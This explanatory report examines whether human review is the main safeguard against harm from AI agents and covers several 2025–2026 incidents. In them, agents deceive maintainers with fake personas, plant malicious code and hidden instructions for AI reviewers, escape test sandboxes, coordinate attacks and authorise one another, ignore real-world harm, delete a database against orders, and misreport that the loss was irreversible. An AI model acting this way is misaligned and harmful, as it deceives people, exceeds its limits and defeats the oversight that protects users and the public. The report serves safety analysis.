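# Whether human review remains the main safeguard against harm from autonomous AI agents

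## What human review of agent actions is, and what else can stop an agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools, for example to run commands or edit files. Human review of an agent means that a person inspects its proposed action, plan, output or record and can stop or reverse what the agent does. Agents are most widely used in software development, and much of what researchers know about reviewing them comes from that field.

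In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, raised the question of how much depends on human review. Agents in one of its security tests had gone onto the open internet and tried, among other things, to get malicious code into a public software project, whose maintainer refused it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Human vigilance was bound to matter more in this test because AISI had deliberately removed some of the technical barriers, giving the agents internet access and switching off the filters that the models' developers normally keep on. It is harder to say how often stopping agents in ordinary use depends on human vigilance, partly because "human review" covers several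 different acts and "main safeguard" can mean at least three things.

### One short run and four places to inspect it

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model inside a loop. The model calls a tool, gets the result and calls another, until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a checkout page that crashes when a customer leaves the phone number blank. The agent reads the files that handle checkout. It runs the project's tests, downloads a package the tests need, changes three lines and runs the tests again. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed change that someone with authority over the project accepts (merges) or rejects. A person can inspect this run at four points.

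**Approving a plan.** Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it explores the project and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. A plan is short, and at that stage the agent has changed nothing. But the plan only describes what the agent will do later, and one approval option moves the session straight into a mode without routine prompts. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of logs from seven projects with human approval gates, notes that what the agent executes can differ from what a person approved. It cites a taxonomy of six ways the software around a model can cause this.

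One form of human review is answering a **permission prompt**, a request for approval that the agent shows its user before a single action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts come before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. The developer in the example would see the exact command that downloads the package. The prompt wouldn't show the rest of the run, and a developer who had never heard of the package would have little basis for a decision.

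**Reviewing the code before a merge.** OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, advises users to treat the agent's suggestions like any other pull request and review the differences between old and new files. The reviewer sees the finished change but not the commands that led to it. For this reason, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, treat the code and the actions as separate things to check. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret, and either may leave no trace in the code. If the downloaded package had copied the developer's passwords, the reviewer would still see a correct three-line fix.

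**Reading the record afterwards.** Codex can export a log of its tool calls, their results and the decisions to approve or deny them, if users turn this on. The log is the fullest of the four things a person can inspect, but it comes too late to prevent the actions it records. A reviewer can still undo some mistakes, such as a bad merge, but a leaked password has to be replaced.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single company, and found four forms of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing afterwards. Real-time monitoring adds to the list above because a person watching the agent work can interrupt it between prompts. A developer who sets controls beforehand uses judgement in deciding, for example, which folders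 an agent may touch, but it is the setting that later stops the agent. People set up nearly every technical barrier this way, so the term "human review" is best kept for judgement about a particular plan, action, output or record.

### Barriers that work without a person's judgement

A technical control is a barrier that works without anyone having to make a judgement at the time. AISI's test illustrates most of the common ones, though some were missing.

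Developers train models to decline harmful requests and to keep within the task. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people, and explained that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models trained this way. Unlike the other barriers, this training is part of the system whose conduct is in doubt, and it makes bad actions less likely but does not rule them out.

Limited permissions can prevent an agent from taking some actions at all. On a user's own machine, Codex can by default write only to the current project and a few temporary folders, and the folder that holds the project's version history is read-only. The cloud version deletes passwords and keys from the environment before the agent starts. Claude Code users can write a rule that blocks a particular tool in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all permission prompts.

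Network limits control which outside addresses an agent can contact. Codex starts with network access off, and a user can turn it on for a list of named sites. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*. Network limits therefore often help pick out the few actions that should need approval.

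Classifiers are programs, usually AI models, that sort requests or actions into allowed and forbidden. The filters that AISI switched off were classifiers that blocked dangerous use of the model. Other classifiers check each of an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced one of these in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). At the time, Claude Code asked a person about every file write and shell command by default. On three of Anthropic's subscription plans, sessions now start with the classifier checking these actions instead.

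Monitoring means watching for signs of trouble and raising an alarm. AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and shut down every run within an hour. The agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. An alarm stops an agent only if a person responds or the alarm triggers an automatic block. AISI now intends to connect its alarms to such blocks.

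A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. Sandboxes often enforce an agent's permission and network limits while it works. AISI ran its agents in virtual machines that kept them away from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The agents attempted harm through the internet connection, which AISI had left open.

People can also use a sandbox to examine something an agent has produced. In security standards, a sandbox used this way is called a detonation chamber. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44* gives the American standard, under which an organisation opens a suspicious attachment or program in isolation to check it for malicious code. A member of the public did much the same with the agent's code in the AISI case. Sandboxed examination is a tool of human review, since somebody has to become suspicious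 before anyone opens the file. The sandbox also has to contain the code. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which the developer Willison (2026) described on his blog, shows that the agent briefly had access to the tester's sandbox.

### Three senses of "main safeguard"

With so many barriers, "the main safeguard" could mean the one people rely on most often, the one that catches the most dangerous actions, or the one without which a particular harm would have happened. These can be very different safeguards, as the following invented example shows.

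A company requires a colleague to read every pull request from its agent, and it cites this rule when customers ask how it keeps the agent safe. Over a year, the agent attempts 50 dangerous actions. Forty are uploads of company files to unknown addresses, and a network block stops them all. Nine are harmful changes in pull requests, and reviewers reject seven of them. The last is a command to wipe the customer database. The user approves the permission prompt without reading it, but the command fails because the agent's account can only read the database. The company relies on code review, but the network block stopped most of the dangerous actions, and a forgotten permission setting saved the database.

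Even in this simple case, the counts can mislead, because an early barrier will stop more actions than an equally good one behind it. Reviewers stopped only seven of the 50 actions, but their catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer or control stops) was seven out of nine for the actions that reached them. Barriers can also overlap. If a classifier behind the network block would have stopped the same 40 uploads, removing either one alone would have let none of them through, so no single barrier is "main" in the third sense for those uploads.

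Each sense needs different evidence. Surveys, company rules and product defaults show what people rely on, and experiments can measure how often a safeguard catches bad actions. Detailed incident reports are almost the only evidence of what would have happened without a given barrier. AISI's remark about human vigilance is a claim about what would have happened without it. The remark concerns a handful of attempts in one test and doesn't give the rate at which people catch bad actions.

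Developers may already rely less on code review than is often assumed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) observes that people often treat line-by-line review as the main form of human oversight, but cites research suggesting that experienced developers control their agents more through prompting, approving plans and checking that the result works.

### Where code review came from

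Code review has by far the longest history of the four points of review, and it began as a way to save money. Michael Fagan moved to software at IBM in 1971 from hardware engineering, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the parts. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls estimates that software teams spent 30% to 80% of their total effort reworking defects. He borrowed a remedy from hardware engineering, which was to have a group of engineers examine the work before it went any further.

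Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a much more formal method than developers use today. A moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester typically took part. They studied the material alone and then met for at most two hours, while a reader, usually the programmer, talked the others through every piece of logic. They looked for errors and left the fixing for later. An error was anything that caused a malfunction or kept the program from meeting its specification. Managers were never to use the results to appraise programmers.

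It worked well for that purpose. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of one 4,439-statement program caught 82% of the errors found in it; testing caught the rest, and six months of use turned up no more. But that percentage counts only errors that somebody eventually found. A flaw that its author had designed to stay hidden through testing and normal use would not have counted as a miss. The procedure depends on an author who wants the errors found, because the author explains the code and the group starts from that explanation.

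Pull requests made review lighter and opened it to strangers. The hosting service GitHub launched without code review. In February 2008, its post *Oh yeah, there's pull requests now* announced a button for asking someone else to take in your changes. Cipriani (2024) writes in *the pull request* that the review process that grew up around the button "was never designed". *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied teams at Microsoft, where people still gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But the hundreds of comments the study classified were less about defects than expected, and review had other benefits, such as spreading knowledge of the code around the team.

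Monperrus uses this history to argue for dropping mandatory human review. He says the practice depended on humans checking other humans. In his view, people approve an agent's long, plausible output because the code looks right and the tests pass, and other agents could check it better and faster. He may be right about routine quality. But the goals he wants agents to take over are finding defects, keeping to a style, sharing knowledge and keeping the team informed. They don't include catching an author who plants a flaw on purpose, and he would still keep human approval for high-risk changes.

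Open-source projects have nonetheless come to depend on review to stop attackers too. GitHub's security report, *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), called careful peer review the last line of defence against attackers who gain access to a project's code, but warned that a good backdoor (a hidden way in for those who know of it) can look exactly like an ordinary programming mistake. It is hard to judge contributors' intent from the code they submit. The attacker who put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression library used in thousands of other projects, began with harmless contributions and won the main maintainer's trust, according to participants in an industry meeting reported in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025).

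Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that known attempts of this sort "were stopped only by luck and manual review", and that the automated checks most projects run on each change cannot detect them. This is evidence for human review in the third sense, but the record omits attempts that nobody noticed, and it is hard to tell how much was due to luck. The XZ backdoor had already got past the maintainer when a performance anomaly exposed it in 2024.

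## Case report: the July 2026 attempt on an open-source project

AISI ran the agents in the July 2026 incident and kept transcripts of what they did, so the record doesn't leave out attempts that nobody noticed, as such records usually do. The security writer Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that AISI afterwards went through all 122 runs of the test, 212,840 messages in total. If a reviewer had let malicious code through, the transcripts would very likely have shown it. AISI found that the most serious attempts had failed, and it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

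### The test and the 19 unsanctioned actions

The agents were playing capture the flag, a standard security exercise in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag. AISI ran seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a newer, harder one. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked without supervision and had internet access so that it could download tools. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

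Some runs were harder still because agents on the new network mistakenly received the instructions for the old one, which prohibited the intended way in. An agent that took these instructions at face value had no permitted route to the flag. According to Gooding, this happened in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs.

AISI found agents acting outside the test on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs, and counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them over nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls this split "a count, not a rate", because AISI had not established that the two models worked under matching conditions. The 19 actions are also not independent, since AISI traces them mainly to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

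### Thirty-four hours on GitHub

The agent first tried the permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then searched the public internet for words connected with the exercise. A project on GitHub happened to match, and the agent wrongly concluded that the simulated network got software from it. It planned to get malicious code into the project, wait for an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network, and take control of a machine there.

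None of this could have worked, since neither the project nor its developer had any connection with AISI. But a merge would still have done damage by spreading the malicious code to anyone who worked on the project and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the program.

The project was myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. The agent created a GitHub account under a false name and opened a pull request that fixed a bug and contained hidden malicious code. It also sent emails and files to two developers under invented names, and hid instructions in a bug report for any AI coding tool that might read it. Some of the emails carried malicious downloads meant to steal a developer's GitHub login, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). With that login, the agent could have merged the pull request itself without a reviewer's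 approval. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the files.

The first person known to have warned that the pull request contained hidden malware had no role in the project. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied without success for more than 20 summer internships. He came across the pull request while looking for open-source projects to help with, so that he would have more to show employers, and posted his warning on the project's page. Reuters later interviewed him and checked his account against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time.

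The agent replied from its first account that the change was harmless. It then created a second account in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who used the program. "Brandt" claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in a figure from AISI's technical report, as described by Willison, the agent planned to post the second opinion a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its verification.

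It also changed its story, editing earlier posts, rewriting the recorded history of its changes, and explaining the malicious code as an accidental leftover from private testing. Meanwhile, it kept trying to get malicious code back in. The Hacker News counts three versions, each replacing one that people in the discussion had exposed.

The replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", Demir told Reuters. He assumed they came from a human rather than an AI agent because the writer was so clearly lying to him. After checking the code again, he stood by his warning, and the maintainer eventually agreed and rejected the pull request "for security reasons".

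### How Demir checked the code

Published accounts of the check differ. Reuters reports that Demir used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to confirm his suspicions, and does not mention a sandbox. AISI's account mentions the sandbox but does not name the tester. SC Media identifies Demir as the person AISI's technical report calls PERSON_C, and reports that he ran the code in his own sandbox and used Claude to help evaluate it.

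It is also unclear which code Demir ran and when. Gooding writes that the code came from a related bug report, not the pull request, and places the test before the public warning. SC Media places the test after the agent's two accounts had answered him. Demir may well have checked more than once. He most likely used both a sandbox and an AI tool, though the evidence for the AI tool is firmer because it comes from his own interview.

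AISI's phrase "human vigilance" describes only part of what happened. Demir became suspicious without any reported alarm or automated check prompting him. But he then used a sandbox to run the code safely, and when two apparent strangers were telling him he was wrong, he got a second opinion from an AI model made by the same company as the agent he was arguing with. Without that second opinion, he might have backed down. The case is good evidence for human review with tools, but weaker evidence for a person simply reading the code.

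### What each barrier stopped

Code review stopped the merge, but it took two people. Demir saw the problem but had to rely on the maintainer to reject the change. It isn't known whether the maintainer, whom Reuters could not reach, would have noticed the malware without the warning. A cautious maintainer might have rejected a stranger's code anyway. If this one would not have, the project's users were protected only because Demir, a student, happened to be looking for something to work on that week.

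The refusal did not end the most serious run, though. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent kept attacking until it reached its token limit, a budget setting that caps how much text a model may process in one run.

Demir was protected because he investigated the attack inside a container, a type of sandbox. Gooding writes that the agent gained only brief access to the container and obtained no passwords. If Demir had run the same code directly on his computer, he could have become the attack's first victim.

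GitHub's checks slowed the agent down. A sign-up test blocked its first attempts to register, but it then got in another way. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the false personas, but both had been able to post during the argument with Demir. In a different run, GitHub suspended an account after an agent used it for malicious projects, and the agent appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

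GitHub also provided the clearest success for a technical control. Gooding reports that code from one run executed in at least 53 of the containers that GitHub uses for Dependabot, its service for updating the outside software that projects depend on. AISI found no evidence that the code escaped the containers or compromised the underlying systems. This containment did not depend on anyone recognising the code as malicious.

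No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, so it was hardly tested. However, according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic later found that agents had repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of eight other Mythos 5 runs.

The agent had used Tor to hide and to get around restrictions on GitHub, which triggered the traffic alert that exposed the incident. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes of the alert on 28 July and soon found the malicious pull request. AISI shut down the evaluation and suspended internal access to four models: Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The alert led AISI to stop the runs still in progress, but if XenoSpectrum is right about the token limit, it was not what ended the attack on myNetwork.

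People blocked the merge, and technical monitoring revealed the incident. Neither could easily have replaced the other. The alert showed unusual traffic but could not reject a pull request, and Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him. Without the alert, the episode would probably have been recorded as one more failed attempt by an unknown attacker, and AISI would have had no reason to look at the other runs. Other projects' records could therefore contain similar attempts by agents that people have attributed to humans.

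### What a single refusal can show

Human review was arguably the main safeguard here in one sense, because without it the malicious code would probably have gone into the project. But it had that role because AISI had removed the barriers that would normally come first. A network rule that let agents download tools but not post to outside websites would have prevented the pull request, the false identities and the argument with Demir. The cyber classifiers, which developers design to block this kind of activity, might also have stopped the attempt, but a test without them can't show that they would have.

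A single refusal is also weak evidence of how often reviewers catch such attempts. If they caught only one in 20, this result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. The project also had unusual help from an outsider who had time to spare and was willing to run the code and argue about it in public.

The case shows that human review can work against a capable agent that lies persistently. It also shows how such an agent can attack the review process. Maintainers judge a stranger's contribution partly by the contributor's history and by what other users think of it, and Gooding points out that an agent can fake both. Piergiorgio Ladisa, who researches software supply-chain security, told Reuters that agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts. Most maintainers will not have someone like Demir for each attempt.

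AISI urges caution in drawing conclusions about ordinary use. It observed a few events under very specific conditions and cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The models are not sold in that configuration, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

### Why the agent kept going

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent's deception was a by-product of trying to complete its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people or explicitly told it not to. The faulty instructions probably made the deception worse, since a task that seems nearly impossible may push a model towards more extreme methods. But they can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way with the correct instructions.

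The security expert Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had taken their instructions too literally and found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. A reader commenting on his post noted that the prompt told agents not to give up if their first approach failed and to try different methods, which gives his conclusion some support.

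Later evidence suggests that this account is incomplete. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October. Citing AISI's findings, XenoSpectrum reports that the model tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions. The model was breaking a rule in those seven runs, although the rule left it no legitimate way to succeed.

A more basic question is whether the agent knew that its targets were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, watched what the model did, and asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.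 The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

A reviewer who reads an agent's record and sees it reason that a target is simulated may mistake an attack for harmless play-acting. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

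Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, one of them in depth. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, and XenoSpectrum adds that Anthropic rated it about as serious as an earlier incident in one of its own evaluations. In five of the eight other runs, the model anticipated that an AI would review its code and tried to plant instructions to sway that reviewer, so an AI reviewer in the maintainer's place would also have been a target. XenoSpectrum also reports that recognising the harm early made an attack less likely, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The myNetwork attempt fits this pattern, since neither the public warning nor the maintainer's refusal stopped the agent.

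### Whether newer models behave better

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer ones were far less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to this, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. If so, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

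By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of unsanctioned attacks for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI tested the model before its release in similar security exercises, with another AI model simulating all the surroundings so that no action could reach a real target. The cyber classifiers were again off, so the test measured what the model would attempt, not what would get through in normal use. Still, these results make it hard to argue that the problem was limited to one model and will disappear with the next generation.

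In August, AISI announced that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently. In late October, XenoSpectrum still listed that review as upcoming.

### What AISI changed

The Record reports that the incident was the third major disclosure in three weeks of agents affecting real systems during tests, after others from OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike in those cases, the agent relied mainly on deceiving people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and started looking for cases it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had by then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, containing close to four million messages.

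AISI had promised to make three changes before it resumed the riskiest tests. Staff would have to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of granting it by default. Real-time monitoring would be able to flag or block actions outside the task. Designers would check that a task could be solved by the intended route and assume that a capable model might go beyond its remit. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute had made these changes by 1 October, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.

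All three changes make it less likely that an outsider will have to catch the next attack. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". An open-source maintainer can't impose such controls on somebody else's agent. AISI advised organisations targeted by such attacks to get the basics of cyber security right and to be cautious when verifying code from outside.

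## Other incident reports: where review was missing, deceived or bypassed

In the AISI case, a stranger noticed the malicious code in time and the maintainer acted on his warning. Other incidents from 2025 and 2026 went worse. In some, nobody was watching the agent. In others, people saw a warning but let the agent continue, objected to a bad change but then accepted it, or had no chance to review the agent's actions before the damage was done.

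### Agents that nobody was watching

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had broken into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing.

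Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given anyone following it plenty of time to step in. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic contacted the three organisations from its first disclosure and reached two, neither of which had detected the intrusion.

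In the best-documented case, Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of add-on software for the Python programming language. PyPI's own security systems automatically removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware, so the package did less damage than 15 installations might otherwise have caused. However, one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. Sandboxed examination, which had protected Demir in the AISI case, gave the agent a way in here. The removal did not stop the agent, which was preparing another package when its session timed out.

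Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised in all four runs that the company's systems were real, but never stopped for that reason. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, realised that the target was real and stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign. But when researchers replayed parts of the run, the model continued the attack most of the time, and Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

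No person is reported to have stopped any of these runs. Anthropic's follow-up experiments with Mythos 5 partly show whether someone could have. Researchers replayed the PyPI run from points near its harmful actions and added a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next step, in 40% when it came three steps earlier, and in none without the message. A person who interrupted at the right moment could probably have halted the attack, but one who gave a warning and went back to other work might well have failed.

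For a supervisor, questioning the agent would have been a poor substitute for watching it, because its answers were most reassuring when the danger was greatest. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged this.

Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search by an AI agent had missed that set. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude, not people, reviewed those. One person reading a transcript a minute would have needed about 85 years of full-time work. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

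That finding is reassuring, but it depends on an AI model's judgement of other AI models' conduct. In a separate test, Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. People remain responsible for reviews on this scale, but they mostly check the AI model that does the reviewing.

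### Warnings that people saw at OpenAI

People at OpenAI had at least three opportunities to stop its agents before the worst happened. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test. They escaped through Artifactory, a service OpenAI had provided for downloading software packages, and also used it as a message board to communicate with one another.

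A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders who handled a later security incident.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

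Then the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. On 5 July, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and rebuilt their message board.

These people were paying attention. The responders on 5 July recognised and repaired a security breach, but they treated it as a software fault when the larger problem was what the agents were trying to do. The relevant facts were spread among several teams. Human review can fail in this way even if each reviewer competently assesses the information they have.

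The attack moved too fast for anyone to approve or refuse individual actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board over about five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

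The agents also developed a kind of approval process that involved no people. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, but their refusals did not bind the rest.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI-assisted system that sorted security signals flagged it. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. They also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The attack also slowed because agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators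 they had identified.

OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, the agents were moving through OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July, an automated alert about unusual account activity led staff to stop the evaluation, and the next day they connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach.

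OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Those monitors were not running on this evaluation. But better detection might not have been enough, because people did receive an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, seeing no need to stop it. A new rule addresses this more directly: responders to the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to trigger shutdowns without waiting for a person.

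Anthropic had a similar problem with human reviewers. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, including some that rewarded cheating, but the reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that imperfect quality control of this kind may have contributed to its incidents. It has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

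### A maintainer argued into a merge

The Fedora case comes closest to what might have happened if the maintainer in the AISI case had given way. Fedora is a widely used version of the Linux operating system. On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson of its quality assurance team warned other developers about what looked like an unsupervised agent working through a contributor's account. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), from the Linux news site LWN, reports that the agent had assigned itself dozens of bug reports it had no power to resolve and closed others with plausible but unhelpful explanations. It had also submitted changes to several other projects, some of which accepted them.

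One change was to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent described it as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the code preserved a setting that seemed unrelated to the bug. When a maintainer reviewed the change and objected, the agent replied with justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

So the reviewer had noticed a problem but gave in to argument. Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, said they had spent a lot of time on what first looked like an eager new contributor. The replies were a little strange, but they answered the team's questions. Answering questions takes an agent almost no effort, while a volunteer has to read each reply and work out whether it makes sense. In the AISI case, Demir had broken a similar deadlock by running the code. There is no report of anyone running the Anaconda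 change before it was merged.

Williamson exposed the agent by looking at many bug reports together and finding a pattern of dozens of odd replies, any one of which might have come from an inexperienced person. He traced suspicious activity in the account's history back to 7 April, seven weeks earlier. Another Fedora developer, Kevin Fenzi, removed the account from its groups so that it should no longer be able to reassign or close bugs.

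The Anaconda team reversed the merge, but It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that two related changes had already shipped in version 45.5 of the installer. Williamson had found nothing that looked outright malicious, but if the changes had been malicious, the reversal would have come too late for anyone already using that version.

Nobody has established who was running the agent. The account's owner reportedly said that someone had stolen his login details. Williamson doubted that the owner had written the messages saying so, because they did not read like his earlier ones. The account had a legitimate history going back at least ten years, but reviewers could not tell from that who or what had written the code.

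### Reviewers outpaced or skipped

An agent can also wear reviewers down by submitting many changes. In February 2026, the security company Socket described a GitHub account called "Kai Gritun", run by an agent, which had opened 103 pull requests in about two weeks. Maintainers merged some of them. The known concern was that the agent was quickly building a record of accepted work, as the XZ attacker had done, rather than that the merged code was harmful. Each maintainer saw one small, apparently useful change and could hardly have judged from it what the account was doing in the other projects.

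Other attacks do harm before a reviewer makes a decision. Many projects run automated workflows, such as tests, as soon as someone opens a pull request. Later that February, an account called "hackerbot-claw", which presented itself as an autonomous security agent, exploited badly configured workflows in several open-source projects. The security company StepSecurity documented the attacks. When an attack worked, the project's own systems ran the attacker's code before a maintainer had decided whether to accept the pull request. Rejecting it afterwards could keep the code out of the project but could not undo what the code had already done. Preventing the harm depended on whoever had set the workflow's permissions, perhaps years before.

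The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Hugging Face. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents changed a private code repository there and opened a draft pull request, which triggered an automated workflow that ran their code. The pull request was closed without a merge, so someone counting merges would record this as an attack that failed at review, although the agents' code had already run.

Agents with direct access to live data can skip review. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the online programming company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. No permission prompt or technical control prevented the agent from changing the data, so Lemkin was relying on it to obey his instruction, and he learned of the deletion only afterwards.

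The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Human review helped here only because the action was reversible and he did not rely on the agent's claim. Replit responded with a technical control, announcing that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

### What incident reports leave out

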